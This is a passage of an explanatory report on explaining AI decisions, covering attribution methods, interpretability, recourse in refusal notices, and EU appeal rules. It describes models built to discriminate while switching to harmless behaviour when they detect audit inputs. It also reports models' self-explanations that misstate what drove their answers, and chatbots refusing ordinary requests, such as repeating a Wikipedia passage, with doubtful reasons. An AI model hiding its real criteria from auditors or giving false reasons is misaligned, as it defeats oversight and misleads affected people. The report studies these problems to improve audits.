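The parts can also be sentences or whole documents. The method compares scores over many runs, so a single unusual output can't be mistaken for the effect of a word. The deployer chooses the score and the threshold to suit the problem. An average works for the tone of a story, but a company checking for toxicity may care about a few bad outputs in a hundred.

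The researchers tried the method on two small open models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 1B. In the first case study, the models wrote news articles from headlines, and a classifier labelled them left, centre or right. The headline "RFK Jr. challenges Trump to debate after 'Democrat plant' accusation" led to right-leaning articles in 8 of 10 runs with each model. With LLaMA, masking "RFK" reduced the count to 3, and so did masking "accusation" and "after" together. With OLMo, masking "Trump" reduced it to 0 and masking "to" reduced it to 1.

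The word "to" is unlikely to carry a political message. A drop from 8 to 1 is unlikely to be chance, but the underscores may have changed the articles by making the headline look like a puzzle. Smaller drops can easily be chance. If the true share of right-leaning articles were 70% and no word had any effect, each word would still have about a 5% chance of falling below the threshold of 5 in 10, and at least one of the ten words would do so about 38% of the time. A deployer that wants to give someone a counterfactual explanation, which the Court of Justice accepted as a possibility in CK's case, should confirm the result with new runs and a more natural replacement.

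The words were more informative when pooled across many explanations. The researchers collected the 20 words that appeared most often in explanations relative to their frequency in the headlines, then looked for them in headlines they had not yet analysed. OLMo's articles leaned right 49.8% of the time for the 100 headlines richest in these words, compared with 38.3% for 100 random headlines. When the researchers replaced the words with synonyms, such as "Israeli prime minister" for "Netanyahu", the share fell to 31.4%. This is good evidence that the wording itself affected the articles.

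The other two case studies were less conclusive. For toxicity, the researchers ran each prompt 100 times because toxic outputs were rare. New prompts built from words in the explanations led to toxic outputs 3.0% of the time, compared with 2.3% for prompts built from random words in the most troublesome prompts. For long story prompts, masking one or two whole sentences often removed the negative tone. But rephrasing those sentences lowered the average negativity only from 0.39 to 0.28, and rephrasing random sentences lowered it to 0.31.

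The method suits chatbot refusals because a simple classifier can recognise them. A provider could mask each word of the request for a flyer in turn and find that refusals depend on the minister's name. It should then try other politicians' names, because a request with the name blanked out is a different request. If the chatbot refuses whatever the wording, the search finds nothing, which suggests that the cause lies in the model or the provider's instructions.

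The main obstacle is the number of runs required. For a 25-word prompt with 20 runs per version, masking single words takes 500 runs and masking every pair takes another 6,000. That is practical for an investigation but not for every refusal.

### Looking inside the model

Each layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token it processes. Researchers have three main ways to interpret them.

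A probe is a small classifier that engineers train to predict something from a model's activations, such as whether a text is harmful. In *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), probes less than 0.2% the size of the model they examined detected harmful content with F1 scores of 83% to 99% on three benchmarks. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are harmful with the share of harmful texts that the probe flags. In *LLM Safety From Within*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined signals from several layers into a detector that takes less computation to run than a model that writes out its verdict.

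Probes can also find information that a model has but does not use in its answer. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) examined sequences of actions by AI agents that were unsafe even though no single message was harmful. Guard models' verdicts missed this risk, but probes could detect it in the models' activations. Something similar could have happened with the post about the bus. If a probe can detect the writer's condemnation of the slur in the classifier's activations, the classifier probably represented the condemnation but gave it too little weight. If no probe can, the classifier may have missed it. Rewriting the policy prompt might fix the first problem, while the second may require a better model.

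A successful probe shows only that the information is present in the model, and it may be detecting something else that tends to occur in the same texts. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) cites evidence that changes in text length can disrupt probes, so a probe that works on short posts needs new tests before a benefits office uses it on long files.

Sparse autoencoders let researchers find features in a model without deciding in advance what to look for. As *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains, a single unit in a neural network often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder translates the network's activations into a much longer list of features, nearly all zero for any given token. It is trained to reconstruct the original activations from as few features as possible. Many of the features respond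 to one recognisable thing, such as text in Chinese.

The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) applies this to moderation. For each of 13 languages, the researchers took 2,000 toxic and 2,000 harmless texts and found the features that were active more often in the toxic ones. Their classifier flags a text if any of a few selected features is active anywhere in it. In English, its F1 score was above 0.90. Features found in English worked less well in Arabic, Chinese and especially Amharic.

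Each of these verdicts can be traced to a feature, a layer and a token, and the explanation is faithful because the classifier's rule consists of those features. However, if one of the selected features responds to slurs, the classifier will flag the post about the bus no matter how clearly the woman condemns the word, as an old keyword filter would. The classifier can also use features that nobody has interpreted, so the explanation may amount to "feature 6,159 was active at the ninth word".

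*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) uses a simple formula based on selected features to describe when a small Llama model refuses requests, then estimates how each of 200 training examples changed that formula. A developer could use this method to find the training examples that made a model refuse harmless political requests, if the formula predicts the model's actual refusals well.

Changing the activations gives stronger evidence than reading them. A researcher can strengthen or suppress a feature while the model runs and see whether the output changes. When a model answered an English question partly in Chinese, the Qwen Team stopped this by suppressing a Chinese-language feature. In a study of bias, Karvonen and Marks located the activation patterns that corresponded to race and gender in open models. Removing these patterns while the models assessed CVs reduced the differences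 in interview rates to below 2.5% in every setting they tested. This shows that the information had influenced the decisions, which a probe alone could not have shown.

Attribution graphs trace how features influence one another between the input and the answer. For the post about the bus, a graph might show a strong path from the slur to "remove" and only a weak one from the condemnation. According to *ADAG* (2026), researchers first find the features that matter for an output and measure the connections between them, then group features with similar roles and describe each group in words. ADAG's software automates the grouping and uses one language model to propose descriptions and another to score them. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) also automates the descriptions, which otherwise take a lot of human work. Automation makes the method more practical, but the descriptions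 also need testing because a language model wrote them.

The graphs are also simplified. Each connection depends on attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) points out that dozens of attention components can affect a single connection, and a graph that shows only the connection does not explain why the model moved that information.

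All three methods require the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A platform that runs an open classifier has them, but an employer that rents a closed model must rely on the provider. An engineer who knows machine learning can train a probe with a few thousand labelled examples. Sparse autoencoders must match the exact model and layer, so most deployers will depend on published ones such as Qwen's. Interpreting an attribution graph still takes a specialist. Changing inputs, by contrast, takes a short script, a budget for repeated runs and someone who understands basic statistics.

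### When methods disagree

Different attribution methods often rank the same words differently. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The invented scores for the post about the bus show how this can happen without anyone making a mistake. Suppose the classifier gives an empty post a probability of 0.05:

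| Part of the post | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| The slur | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Everything else | 0.04 | 0.17 |

Both columns are correct, but they measure different things. Leave-one-out measures what each part adds when the other is already there. The Shapley value averages this with what the part adds on its own. On its own, without the slur, the rest of the post raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.35.

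The choice can matter more in lending, where facts about a customer tend to be correlated. To hide a customer's account balance, one version of SHAP fills in balances from other customers at random, even if they are implausible for someone the customer's age. Another version uses only balances that fit the rest of the application. Sarpong and Commey warn that the two versions can give contradictory explanations of the same credit score.

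Before treating a disagreement as real, they suggest checking that both methods explain the same output, divide the input into the same parts and replace hidden parts in the same way. The next step is to increase the number of samples to see whether the difference was noise. *GRANITE* (2026) attributes disagreements to similar causes and looks for groups of cases in which the methods agree. Asking the model to resolve the disagreement is unlikely to help. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026), the words that ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 rated as important often differed from the ones they changed to reverse their answers.

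This advice resolves many disputes between researchers, but a refused borrower needs to know which answer applies to her. As with a model's own explanations, the test has to match the claim in the notice. Scores from LIME or SHAP can help in choosing what to test, but they are poor evidence for what a person should change. Nguyen cites a proof that popular methods, including SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at tasks such as finding a change that would reverse a decision.

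### Choosing the flattering explanation

If several methods give different answers, a deployer can publish the one that makes it look best. In the example above, the platform could use the Shapley values to announce that context accounted for a fifth of the classifier's score (0.17 of 0.87). Users would assume that the context had counted in the woman's favour, when it had counted against her. Many charts make this easier by showing the size of each input's contribution but not its direction.

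A deployer could also build a system to produce misleading explanations. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack that exploits the artificial inputs LIME and SHAP create. A lender could train a model that discriminates against real applicants but switches to harmless criteria when an application looks artificial. The explanations would then describe the harmless criteria.

The best defence against selective reporting is to fix the method and its settings before anyone sees the results. Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items to report, including the exact output, how the input was divided and what replaced the hidden parts. An honest deployer can follow it easily, and an auditor can use it to repeat the calculation. A checklist won't expose a model built to deceive, so auditors also need to run their own tests with realistic applications that differ in one detail. The deployer should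 not know in advance which applications they will use.

### What a reader can do with a score

"Slur: 0.57" means little to most people. The woman can't learn from it which rule she broke, why the exception did not help her or what she can do about the decision. A map of coloured words is easier to look at but no more informative, and a reader may take it as proof that the decision was sound.

Scoring phrases instead of single words helps somewhat. *CafGa* (2025) describes a tool that lets people group words into meaningful phrases before it calculates the scores. Four expert users compared explanations other people had made this way with two automated versions, and rated the human-made ones most helpful in 64% of comparisons. A study of four experts can't show what a rejected applicant would understand, but scoring "nobody should have to hear that word" as one phrase is clearly more useful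 than scoring each of its words.

Most affected people should never see the scores. The scores are useful because they help the deployer find out what happened, so that it can correct a mistake or explain the cause accurately. A moderator could benefit more directly from a note that the classifier gave almost no weight to the sentence condemning the slur, because she would then know where to look.

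| Method | User notice | Reviewer's screen | Debugging session | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME and SHAP scores | No | Highlighted phrases that show whether each counted for or against the user | Finds irrelevant words that affect decisions | Only with settings fixed in advance and the auditor's own tests |
| Comprehensiveness and sufficiency | No | A warning that the context barely counted | Finds exceptions the classifier ignores | Yes, averaged over many cases |
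| Prompt counterfactuals | Yes, once new runs confirm the change | The change and how often it altered the result | Finds words that trigger refusals | Yes, with realistic replacements |
| Probes | No | At most a flag for a closer look | Shows whether the model registered a fact | Supporting evidence, if the auditor has the weights |
| Sparse autoencoders | No | No | Finds features to suppress and test | Supporting evidence, if the auditor has the weights |
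| Attribution graphs | No | No | Yes, for a few important cases | Rarely, because of the work involved |

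## Writing an explanation a person can act on

A family applying for public housing in the United States has assets above the $100,000 limit and also owns a home it could live in. Under the federal rules, either fact is enough for a refusal. The agency refuses the application, and a language model is used to write the explanation, which correctly states that the family's assets exceed the limit and cites the right regulation, but doesn't mention the home. The family brings its assets under the limit and applies again, and the agency refuses again because of the home.

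The example comes from *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026). The family is invented, but the explanation is real output from Gemma-4-12B, a small open model. The explanation is faithful because the asset limit did rule the family out, but it could still fail a test that changes the cited fact. A tester who lowered the assets and reran the decision would get another refusal, and might wrongly conclude that the assets had played no part.

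### Why one correct reason can fail

This explanation lacks what Arunkumar V calls recourse validity. An explanation has recourse validity if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision without changing the request. For example, a student who wants a federal grant has no recourse if the only way to get approved is to apply for a loan instead.

Anyone who has the rules can work out whether an explanation passes:

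1. List the reasons. A reason here is a smallest set of facts that guarantees a refusal, whatever the other facts are. The family has two reasons, {assets above the limit} and {owns a suitable home}.
2. To reverse the decision, the family must change at least one fact in every reason, because any reason it leaves intact still leads to a refusal.
3. The explanation therefore passes only if the facts it cites, leaving out those that define the request, include at least one from every reason. If C is the set of those facts, C ∩ R must not be empty for any reason R.

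An explanation that gives one reason in full passes only if that reason shares a fact with each of the others. The family's two reasons share no facts, so giving either one alone fails. In a set of permission rules modelled on GitHub, the reasons all include the user's role, so giving any one of them points the user to a change that removes them all.

### What 20 models wrote

Arunkumar V turned seven sets of rules into programs. Four control access to documents, code and computing resources, and three decide eligibility for US food assistance, public housing and student aid. Each set allows only a few thousand combinations of facts, so a program could compute every reason for every refusal. In six of the seven sets, at least 95% of the refusals with several reasons would have stood whichever single reason the person resolved. These shares count every combination of facts equally, so they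 don't show how often real applicants face the problem.

The study drew 60 refusals from each set, half with one reason and half with several, for 420 cases in all. Twenty models wrote 141,750 explanations of these refusals. One of the models, Qwen3-14B, listed the facts each explanation cited. A person checked 200 of these lists and reached the same verdict on recourse for 95% of them.

When a refusal had several reasons, checking whether an explanation was correct did little to reveal whether it offered recourse. The study scored how well each check predicted recourse, with 0.5 being chance and 1 perfect. Checking that the explanation cited a true reason scored 0.93 for refusals with one reason, using the smaller open models, but 0.49 for refusals with several, across all 20 models. Of the explanations that gave at least one reason in full, 37% left the person without recourse.

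Language models did only slightly better at judging whether the reasons in the explanations were correct. Three judges rated 84% to 89% of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5, and their ratings scored between 0.56 and 0.62. When asked whether the person would succeed by changing exactly the facts named, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97 and Gemma-4-31B 0.92, but Qwen3.8-27B scored only 0.67. A deployer can use a model for this second check if it first tests the model on cases with known answers.

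Stronger models offered recourse far more often, and so did models that reasoned first. With reasoning turned on, or turned up, four open models rose from between 40% and 77% to between 89% and 99%. All groups did worse as the number of reasons grew:

| Reasons for the refusal | Small open models | Small open models asked for every rule | Open models with reasoning | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
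| 2 | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% |

Adding one sentence to the prompt to ask for every rule raised recourse validity by 14 to 61 percentage points in all 14 open models that had started below 90%. The explanations also became longer, and most small models cited more facts that weren't part of any reason. An explanation that listed everything in the file would always have recourse validity, so a deployer should also check for irrelevant facts.

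Asking three small models exactly what the person would need to change made almost no difference, but giving them the complete list of reasons raised the average to 95%. A deployer whose decisions follow written rules should therefore have software compute the reasons and use the language model only to word them. A chatbot that explains decisions without seeing the rules is a poor substitute. Gemma-4-31B offered recourse in every housing case with the rules and in 15% without them.

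Recourse validity is a generous standard, because an explanation passes if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision, even if it never suggests that change. Arunkumar V also tested the advice as written. When three small models had to state what should change, 81% to 86% of their explanations proposed something specific, but making those changes reversed the decision in only 17% to 21% of cases. When 13 models addressed explanations to the applicant, their advice worked 8% to 56% of the time, depending on the model. A deployer can avoid sending bad advice by first checking it against the decision rules.

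The study also allows facts to change independently, although in real life they often affect each other. For example, if the family sells its home, the money may push its assets further over the limit. The study had no human participants, so it measured whether a change would work, not whether an applicant would understand the explanation or manage to make the change.

Above all, the method needs explicit rules. When a language model weighs a whole CV, nobody can compute a complete list of reasons. The employer can only test whether changing the cited facts changes the recommendation. The method suits systems in which a model answers factual questions and ordinary software applies the rules to the answers.

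### How many reasons to give

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9*, its official commentary on the adverse action notices US lenders send, sets no fixed number of reasons but describes giving more than four as "not likely to be helpful to the applicant".

A short list of reasons works better for a scorecard than for a set of strict rules, because points for one factor can make up for another. But the list can still mislead. In the invented scorecard from the earlier discussion of adverse action notices, the applicant had 57 points, while people near the cut-off averaged 95. If a notice named only her two largest shortfalls, missed payments and time in job, and she raised both to the average, she would have 90 points, which could still be too low.

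When breaking any one rule is enough for a refusal, a fifth reason matters as much as the first. If a lender refuses someone because of an automatic-denial factor, such as a bankruptcy, the commentary requires it to disclose that factor. But if an applicant fails at the scoring stage and the lender stops there, the reasons must come from that stage. She could then improve her score, apply again and fail a later stage that nobody had mentioned. The lender could warn her in the first refusal that it had not carried out the remaining checks.

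Arunkumar V recommends that explanations of eligibility decisions give every reason, or at least state that there is more than one. The commentary doesn't forbid this. A long list is easier to use if the notice begins with the number of separate obstacles and groups those that the same document or payment would resolve.

### Reasons nobody can change

*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues, 2024) describes a related problem, "reasons without recourse". Lenders often list the factors with the highest SHAP scores as the reasons in a notice. In one example, a notice produced this way lists four factors, including the applicant's age, and changing any single one would not have reversed the refusal. Changes to two unlisted factors, her monthly income and whether she had several credit lines, could have reversed it.

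Their alternative score for a factor is the share of possible changes to that factor alone that would reverse the decision. Suppose a refused applicant is 24, has three loans and has no guarantor. The lender's model would approve her with two loans, refuse her with one and approve her with none, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Having a guarantor scores 1 because adding one would reverse the decision, and age scores 0 because no change to it would. The refusal at one loan is a reason to put a tested value in the notice, such as "two loans", instead of "fewer loans".

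If every factor scores 0, either nothing the applicant can do will help or she must change several things at once, like the family with the home. When nothing will help, Cheon and colleagues suggest withholding the explanation and alerting developers or regulators. Alerting them makes sense, but US lenders are not allowed to withhold the principal reasons, and the applicant needs to know that reapplying is pointless. Such cases may be common. In Arunkumar V's versions of the benefit rules, facts such as age or citizenship settled the outcome in 45% to 86% of the possible refusals that had several reasons.

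A lender also must not replace a reason the applicant cannot change with a more useful one. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that adverse action notices are also meant to deter discrimination. They could not do so if a lender could refuse someone because of a protected characteristic and then give an innocuous reason. A notice should therefore state separately what led to the decision and what the applicant can change.

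### Can usefulness replace faithfulness?

Recourse is one form of what researchers call actionability. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026), an opinion paper, argues that a model's self-explanations can help people make better decisions even if they are unfaithful. It calls for measuring that help directly, for example by comparing people's decisions with and without the explanation. A doctor could benefit from a model's arguments for and against a diagnosis, whatever led the model to produce them.

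Herrewijnen and colleagues present actionability as a complement to faithfulness, because they consider it unsafe to act on an unfaithful explanation. But they argue that most existing tests of faithfulness don't suit language models, whose answers can change between runs or because of a comma. If they are right, a deployer often can't confirm that an explanation is safe to act on. Written rules largely avoid this problem, because the deployer can check the explanation against them without knowing how the model produced it.

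When the model itself makes the decision, rerunning it many times can still show whether a piece of advice works. This helps the applicant, but it can't establish why the model refused her. For example, a lender whose model penalised an ethnic group could truthfully tell each refused member that a higher income would reverse the decision, without revealing the discrimination.

### Removal notices

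A user whose post is removed can edit it or appeal. Suppose software recorded that the post about the bus contained an ethnic slur and quoted a stranger, but wrongly recorded that the woman did not condemn the word. A notice that cited only the slur would have recourse validity, because the post would stay up without the slur. But she would learn only to delete a word that the policy lets her quote when she condemns it. A removal notice also has to state this exception and explain why the platform did not apply it.

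Platforms can ask a model to quote the rule it applied. In experiments with Bluesky's policy, Majumdar and colleagues asked each model, after its decision, for two or three sentences of explanation and exact quotations from the policy. Software can check whether the quotations appear there. A notice should also quote the words in the post that the platform relied on, which the researchers did not request. If ordinary software applied the rule, it can insert the correct clause without a model.

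*LLMs to the Rescue* (Aspromonte, Ferraris and colleagues, 2024), an older project, generated explanations for moderation decisions when nobody had recorded the clause each one relied on. It collected 7,000 statements of reasons from Booking.com, LinkedIn and Reddit. The system searched the terms in force at the time for relevant passages, then one language model agent trimmed them and another wrote an explanation. Three experts rated samples of the explanations from 1 to 5. Average scores ranged from 4.6 to 5.0 for readability and from 3.8 to 4.7 for accuracy, which here meant keeping the relevant content of the terms.

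The system had no access to the removed posts because the public database leaves them out. One explanation for a Reddit user cited the rule against sharing intimate images without consent and listed several kinds of image it covers, from leaked photos to deepfakes. The user would not know which of these Reddit thought she had posted. Aspromonte and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their method suits a help page better than a notice because it finds a rule that fits the platform's statement, which may not be the rule the platform applied.

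The database's categories are also a weak guide to the rule. According to *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, the catch-all category for other breaches of a platform's terms includes subjects such as nudity and age restrictions, which overlap with more specific categories. The study used a language model to match passages in platforms' terms to the categories, but the one human annotator who checked the labels agreed with only about 30% of them. Platforms can avoid this guesswork by recording the clause they applied when they make the decision.

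### Detail and evasion

Platforms worry that detailed notices will teach people how to get around the rules. Several participants in *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) described this fear and said that, because of it, users can't understand decisions and may not even notice them.

Persistent abusers can learn a lot from which messages get through and which are blocked, even without reading the notices. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) found that a small number of users on the gaming platform sent most of the harmful messages, and that users tried new versions of blocked ones. Roblox appeared to judge messages mostly one at a time, so watching for repeated attempts might do more to stop abusers than withholding reasons from everyone.

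A platform can also choose a system that is harder to game. *Responsiveness Verification* (2025) compared models that detect automated accounts. The most accurate one was 60% susceptible to gaming by the study's measure. Using only features that accounts can't change reduced this to zero but also lowered accuracy from 0.763 to 0.570, where 0.5 is chance. Checking exactly which changes an account could make led to a better compromise, with 9.9% susceptibility and an accuracy of 0.727.

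A notice can usually name the rule, the passage and the exception without much risk, because the policy is public and the user wrote the post. The platform has better grounds for withholding the full prompt, the exact threshold or the signals it uses to link fake accounts. Even a modest notice carries some risk, since someone who learns that a post stayed down because it lacked condemnation could add an insincere "nobody should say this" next time. The platform can still tell honest users about the exception and have people check a sample of the posts allowed under it.

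Arunkumar V notes that complete reasons can help an attacker probe a computer system's access rules. The balance is different for public benefits, because a housing applicant who learns only one of three reasons for a denial may lose months of support.

### Refusals by generative systems

When a chatbot refuses a request, the user likewise needs to know what the system left out, which rule applied, and what she can change or where she can object. The reasons models now give are often a poor basis for such an explanation. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tested models mainly with Wikipedia articles and grouped their reasons for refusing under length, content policy, misinformation and legal risk. Some of these reasons were doubtful. One refusal described a passage about the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang as both very long and sensitive, and the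 researchers were sceptical that repeating Wikipedia exposes a company to much legal risk.

A provider can test whether the reason a chatbot gives for refusing a request is one the user can act on. If the stated reason is the length of a passage, the provider can shorten the passage without changing its subject and send it several times. If the chatbot still refuses, acting on the stated reason won't help the user.

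When a separate filter blocks an answer, the software can identify the filter and show a fixed explanation for it. When the model itself declines, the provider could have it choose a reason from a published list of rules, then test whether those choices match the model's behaviour. Without such a test, it is more honest to say "the model declined this request, and we cannot confirm why" than to cite a policy that may not exist.

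For the flyer criticising a minister, a useful refusal might read: "I've written the flyer but left out the claim that the minister took bribes, because our rules require a published source for accusations of crime. If you add one, I can include the claim." The provider should check that the system does include the claim once the user adds a source. If someone asks for help making a weapon, the reply can name the rule without suggesting a way around it.

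### Explanations that differ between groups

Even when a decision is fair, its explanation may be worse for some people than for others. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, tested letters about refusals in lending, employment and education. A conventional model made each decision without using protected characteristics, SHAP identified the three most important factors, and one of five language models turned them into a letter. In one good passage, a letter told a loan applicant that they had asked for 48 months to repay, while approved applicants averaged about 18.

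The researchers produced three versions of each letter. In the first, the language model knew the person's protected characteristics, such as sex or race. In the second it did not, and in the third the researchers swapped one of them while keeping everything else the same. They found two separate problems:

- The letters were less accurate for some groups because the models misread certain facts that were more common in those groups. Suppose a model assumes that having no current account counts against a borrower, even when it counted in her favour. If more women than men lack an account, more women will get a false letter, even if the model never learns anyone's sex. A more faithful model removed these differences.
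- When the models knew the protected characteristics, they explained less to some groups, or described them more negatively, often in line with stereotypes. Withholding the characteristics removed most of these differences.

A deployer therefore needs both remedies. Van den Bulck and colleagues also recommend auditing the letters separately from the decisions, using all three versions.

Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked five models to justify fixed decisions about pairs of people who differed only in signs of characteristics such as gender, race or religion. All eight measures of the explanations, including length and tone, differed significantly across 400 pairs. But the test compared the absolute size of each difference with zero. Two explanations rarely have exactly the same length, so the test would find a difference even if neither group received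 worse explanations overall.

Explanations for women were about 17 words longer than those for men. Explanations for Muslims contained about 1.5 fewer distinct points than those for Christians, though this result rests on eight scenarios. Four of 25 such comparisons were significant, and chance alone would produce about one. Telling two of the models to ignore personal characteristics, or to treat everyone equally, did not significantly reduce the differences in length or tone.

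An instruction to be fair therefore protects people less than a fixed form with the same fields for everyone. In the United States, unequal letters may also have become harder to challenge as credit discrimination. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), Regulation B has had no "effects test" since 21 July 2026. The test covered practices that treat everyone alike but affect some groups worse than others. Each notice must still give accurate reasons.

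### Two notices rewritten

For the post about the bus, a weak notice would be: "We removed your post because it violated our hate speech policy." If the platform's software had answered separate factual questions, the notice could be:

> We removed your post of 12 November throughout the EU. The removal has no end date, and your account stays open. Section 4 of our hate speech policy bans slurs but lets you quote one to condemn it. Our software recorded that your post quotes a stranger and spells out a slur for an ethnic group. It did not apply the exception because it recorded that you did not condemn the word. Nobody reported the post, and nobody on our staff read it before we removed it. If you did condemn the word, you can tell us where in a complaint. You can complain free of charge within six months, and a person will read the whole post. You can also go to a certified dispute body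 or to court. You may post the story again without spelling out the word, but you do not have to do this to complain.

The woman can now see the mistake and answer it by pointing to her own sentence, which said that nobody should have to hear that word. Software can fill in the whole notice from the record. If the classifier had returned only a verdict, the platform could not have truthfully written the notice's second paragraph.

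For the housing application, a weak notice would be: "We refused your application because your assets exceed the $100,000 limit." A better one, with invented details, would be:

> We have refused your application for public housing because two rules each prevent us from accepting it. First, your family's net assets are $112,000, and the limit is $100,000. Second, you own a home that, according to your application, is suitable for your family to live in, and we found no exception that applies. Changing only one of these facts will not change our decision. If you sell the home, the money may count towards your assets, so please talk to us before you do. Both facts come from your form of 3 October. If either is wrong, or if the home is not suitable for your family, you can send us evidence by 15 January, and a caseworker who has not worked on your application will review it. Software applied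 the rules, and a language model helped to write this letter.

Before sending the letter, the agency can rerun the application with lower assets, then without the home, and then with both changes. Only the last run should end in acceptance.

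## Checking explanations through human review, appeals and audits

The notices for the removed post and the refused housing application both include a promise that a person will review the decision. A reviewer can discover that a stated reason is wrong if she looks at the case itself and not only at the explanation. But she sees only the decisions people appeal, and most people never appeal, so the deployer also has to audit decisions that nobody has challenged.

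### What makes a review meaningful

*Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, guidance from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), recommends examining a reviewer's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence. In practice, the reviewer must be able to change the outcome herself. A moderator whose own rating falls whenever she disagrees with the software has little real authority. She also needs time to read the whole post and the relevant part of the policy, including its exceptions, which she can't do if her employer expects a decision every ten seconds.

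The reviewer must see more than what the model wrote. In a benefits office, she needs the original file, because a summary that omits a doctor's letter will mislead her just as it misled the first caseworker. She must also be willing to disagree with the software, which is the hardest condition to verify.

Mixing cases with known answers into a reviewer's queue tests her judgment better than counting how often she disagrees with the model. Suppose 30 of 1,000 removals are wrong. A reviewer who overturns 30 removals at random looks suitably independent, but on average she finds only about one of the wrong ones. The known cases can include wrong verdicts that come with a fluent rationale. If reviewers correct 36 of 40 wrong verdicts when they see only the post, but 22 of 40 comparable ones when they also see the rationale, the rationale is making the review worse.

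### Whether explanations help reviewers

Platforms first hoped that explanations would save time. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) tested this with professional moderators in *Explainability and Hate Speech*. Structured explanations, which link parts of a post to parts of the policy, cut moderators' decision time by 7.4%, or about four seconds on a one-minute case. Generic explanations did not speed them up, and moderators often ignored them. However, speed is a poor measure of review quality, because moderators also decide faster when they stop questioning the software.

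In experiments that Gagan Bansal and colleagues published in 2021, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. But in a 2023 study by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, people who solved difficult mazes with an AI's help relied less on its wrong answers when an explanation made those answers easier to check.

Recent experiments with language models fit both results. Explanations could keep people from noticing errors when they had no way to check the answers. In the German experiment on reporting illegal posts, however, people resisted wrong advice better when the assistant argued for several provisions. The participants were not professional moderators, who know the rules better but also see far more cases and may get used to agreeing with the assistant.

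An explanation is most useful to a reviewer when she can quickly compare it with the case. For example, the screen could show a sentence from the post, "nobody should have to hear that word", next to the policy's exception for condemning hate speech, so that she can check whether the exception applies. If it said only "This post attacks an ethnic group", she would have to trust the classifier. The platform could also have the reviewer record her own verdict before she sees the model's. This loses most of the time the model saves, so it suits appeals and account closures better than routine checks.

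### Complaints to the platform

Article 20 of the DSA gives users six months to complain, but it does not bind small platforms. Someone who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. The platform must handle complaints diligently, reverse wrong decisions, and give reasons for its answer. Under Article 20(6), qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, which the platform may not take "solely on the basis of automated means".

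A 2024 analysis on the legal blog Verfassungsblog suggests that this wording doesn't require a person to examine every complaint, because staff could supervise the process at a higher level. The wording does seem to allow that. But if the platform answered the woman's complaint by running its classifier again, she would probably lose even though the exception covers her post, since the classifier returned "remove" in 13 of 20 runs in the engineer's test. The platform would struggle to call that diligent, whoever was supervising. If the decision significantly affects her, she may also have a right under the GDPR to have a person intervene.

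A human reviewer also needs to know what the user objects to. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that people appealing on Facebook and Instagram could not explain why they disagreed or provide evidence. Meta has since agreed to add a text box and let users attach up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). The commitments became legally binding on 30 November 2026, and Meta has four months to carry them out, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*.

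With a text box, the woman could write that she quoted the slur to condemn it and point to the sentence where she did so, but this will help her only if someone reads what she writes. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* that the campaign group Repro Uncensored wants Meta to say who will examine users' evidence, to what extent software will do it, and by what deadlines wrongful suspensions will be lifted. The Commission told Ströbele Romero's outlet, netzpolitik.org, that closing this part of its case did not mean it had found that Meta complies with all the rules on reporting content.

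### How often platforms reverse their decisions

Platforms reverse many decisions when users complain. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions appealed since the DSA began to apply. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the reports that very large platforms filed for the second half of 2025. Platforms that disclosed outcomes fully or partly reversed their decisions in 17.7 million of the 45.3 million complaints they ruled on, or 39%. Google Search reported another 17.8 million complaints but didn't disclose their outcomes.

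TikTok reversed 46.2% of the decisions that users complained about, YouTube 9.6% and the online shop SHEIN 93.5%. Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing the DSA offers to a "self-graded error rate", but it also depends on who complains and how the platform reviews complaints. YouTube's rate may be low because it makes fewer mistakes, rejects more valid complaints or receives more unfounded ones. The DSA allows suspensions for repeatedly submitting "manifestly unfounded" complaints, and YouTube imposed about 1.5 million of them in the same six months. This could mean that YouTube receives many unfounded complaints or that it judges complaints strictly, since YouTube itself decides which ones are unfounded.

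### Out-of-court dispute bodies

Under Article 21, a user can take a dispute with a platform to a certified dispute body without first using the platform's own complaints system. These bodies are independent of the platforms, but their decisions are not binding. Eleven now accept cases. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) explain in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* that all are free to users and that the platforms pay whether they win or lose.

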